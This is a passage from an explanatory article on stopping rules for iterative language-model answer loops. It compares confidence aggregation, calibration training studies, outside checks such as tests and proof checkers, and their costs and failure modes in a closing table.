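The product worked better for whole answers and the minimum for single claims. With the product, the overall confidence can be very low even when the confidence in every claim is fairly high, as in the earlier example of ten claims at 80%. With the minimum, the overall confidence is low only if at least one claim's confidence is low, which encourages the model to identify the weakest claim. A controller could therefore use the product to decide whether to stop and the minimum to decide which claim to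 revise.

### Learning from the model's own answers

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler form of training. Models wrote several solutions to each math problem, then trained on the correct ones. They also trained on a yes-or-no question about whether each solution, including the wrong ones, was correct. The probability of "yes" served as the confidence.

Compared with the original models, ECE fell in three of the six and rose in the other three, while AUROC rose in all six. For Qwen3-4B, ECE worsened from 0.09 to 0.14, but AUROC improved from 0.68 to 0.84. That change could still benefit a controller, because a fitted correction can repair the scale of the confidence reports but usually can't improve their ranking.

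In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, an attempt to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to report its own consistency went badly. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Its target confidence in training ranged from 5% if all ten answers were wrong to 95% if all ten were right. The registered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct.

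That filter removed nearly all the low targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to report doubt. After training, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all of its reports were still at the top of the scale.

A second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model now reported either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. On new trivia questions, 77% of the answers it rated at 95% were right, compared with 22% of those it rated at 5%. A controller could use that difference, but it could not adjust the threshold to accept slightly more or fewer answers. The better stopping signal also came with a large drop in accuracy, to 7.5 points below the level before training.

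In September 2026, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues published a method for training a model to state its confidence without knowing the correct answers. They measured token-probability confidence in trial answers partway through the reasoning, then trained the model to write that confidence as a percentage from the same partial reasoning. They used 600 competition math problems and gave no reward for shorter reasoning.

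The trained models nevertheless reasoned more briefly, even though they were not asked for their confidence or stopped early. Four models used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, and up to 25% fewer on one benchmark, while average accuracy changed by about a point or less. The savings disappeared when the researchers shuffled the confidence targets between examples, so they depended on pairing reasoning with the correct confidence. It is still unclear why the training shortened the reasoning.

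The training also spread one model's reports over a much wider range of values, which could help with saturation. But Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues did not test a controller that uses those reports to decide when to stop. The training used the model's own token probabilities as targets, so the reports would probably be overconfident wherever those probabilities are too high.

### Checks from outside the model

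The outside checks that could replace a fixed minimum can also replace the confidence signal. After each draft, the controller might run a program's tests, send a proof to a proof checker or look up a claim in a trusted source, and stop if the draft passes.

Passing a check is stronger evidence for some checks than for others. A proof checker verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, so an invalid proof should not pass. But someone has to translate the question into formal language first, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement will still pass. Tests cover only the cases that someone wrote. Retrieved evidence can be wrong or irrelevant, and the system often needs a language model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, which brings back some of the problems of self-assessment.

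Incomplete tests also give wrong answers repeated chances to pass. Suppose a model can't solve a programming problem, but each new draft has a 10% chance of passing the available tests anyway. Over ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

This resembles the problem of lucky high reports, except that the luck comes from new drafts, because rerunning a reliable test on an unchanged program gives the same result. A builder can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of the loop and running them once on the program the loop returns.

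A check can use more tokens than it saves by stopping a loop early. In one version of Shrivastava's loop, a language model judge scored every draft using the source passages and the known correct answer, and the loop could also stop when the score no longer improved. It stopped after 2.4 rounds on average, but the scoring made it use 129% more tokens than six rounds without a judge, and quality did not improve. A live system would not have the correct answer, so it would need a different check.

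### The options compared

The table compares these methods with the cap and the minimum-step rule, for a loop that would otherwise stop as soon as a single self-reported confidence reached a fixed threshold τ.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on reported confidence | The reported number | None if the cap is above τ; every loop runs to its limit if it is below | Has no effect or disables the threshold |
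| Minimum-step rule | The iteration count | More iterations for every loop that would have stopped sooner | Reworks right answers and sometimes breaks them |
| Stopping when drafts stop changing | The text of the drafts | A small embedding model and usually at least three drafts | Accepts a stable wrong answer |
| Threshold set on labelled examples | A confidence signal and similar questions with known answers | Test runs on the labelled questions | Loses its guarantee when the questions change |
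| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internals and many example chains | Separate training for each model, then little per question | Stops too early or too late on hard questions |
| Training for accurate reports | Permission to train the model and, for most methods, known answers | A training run | Works less well on new subjects and can lower accuracy |
| Outside check | A test, proof checker or source that fits the question | One check per draft | Has nothing to run on many questions, or passes a wrong answer |
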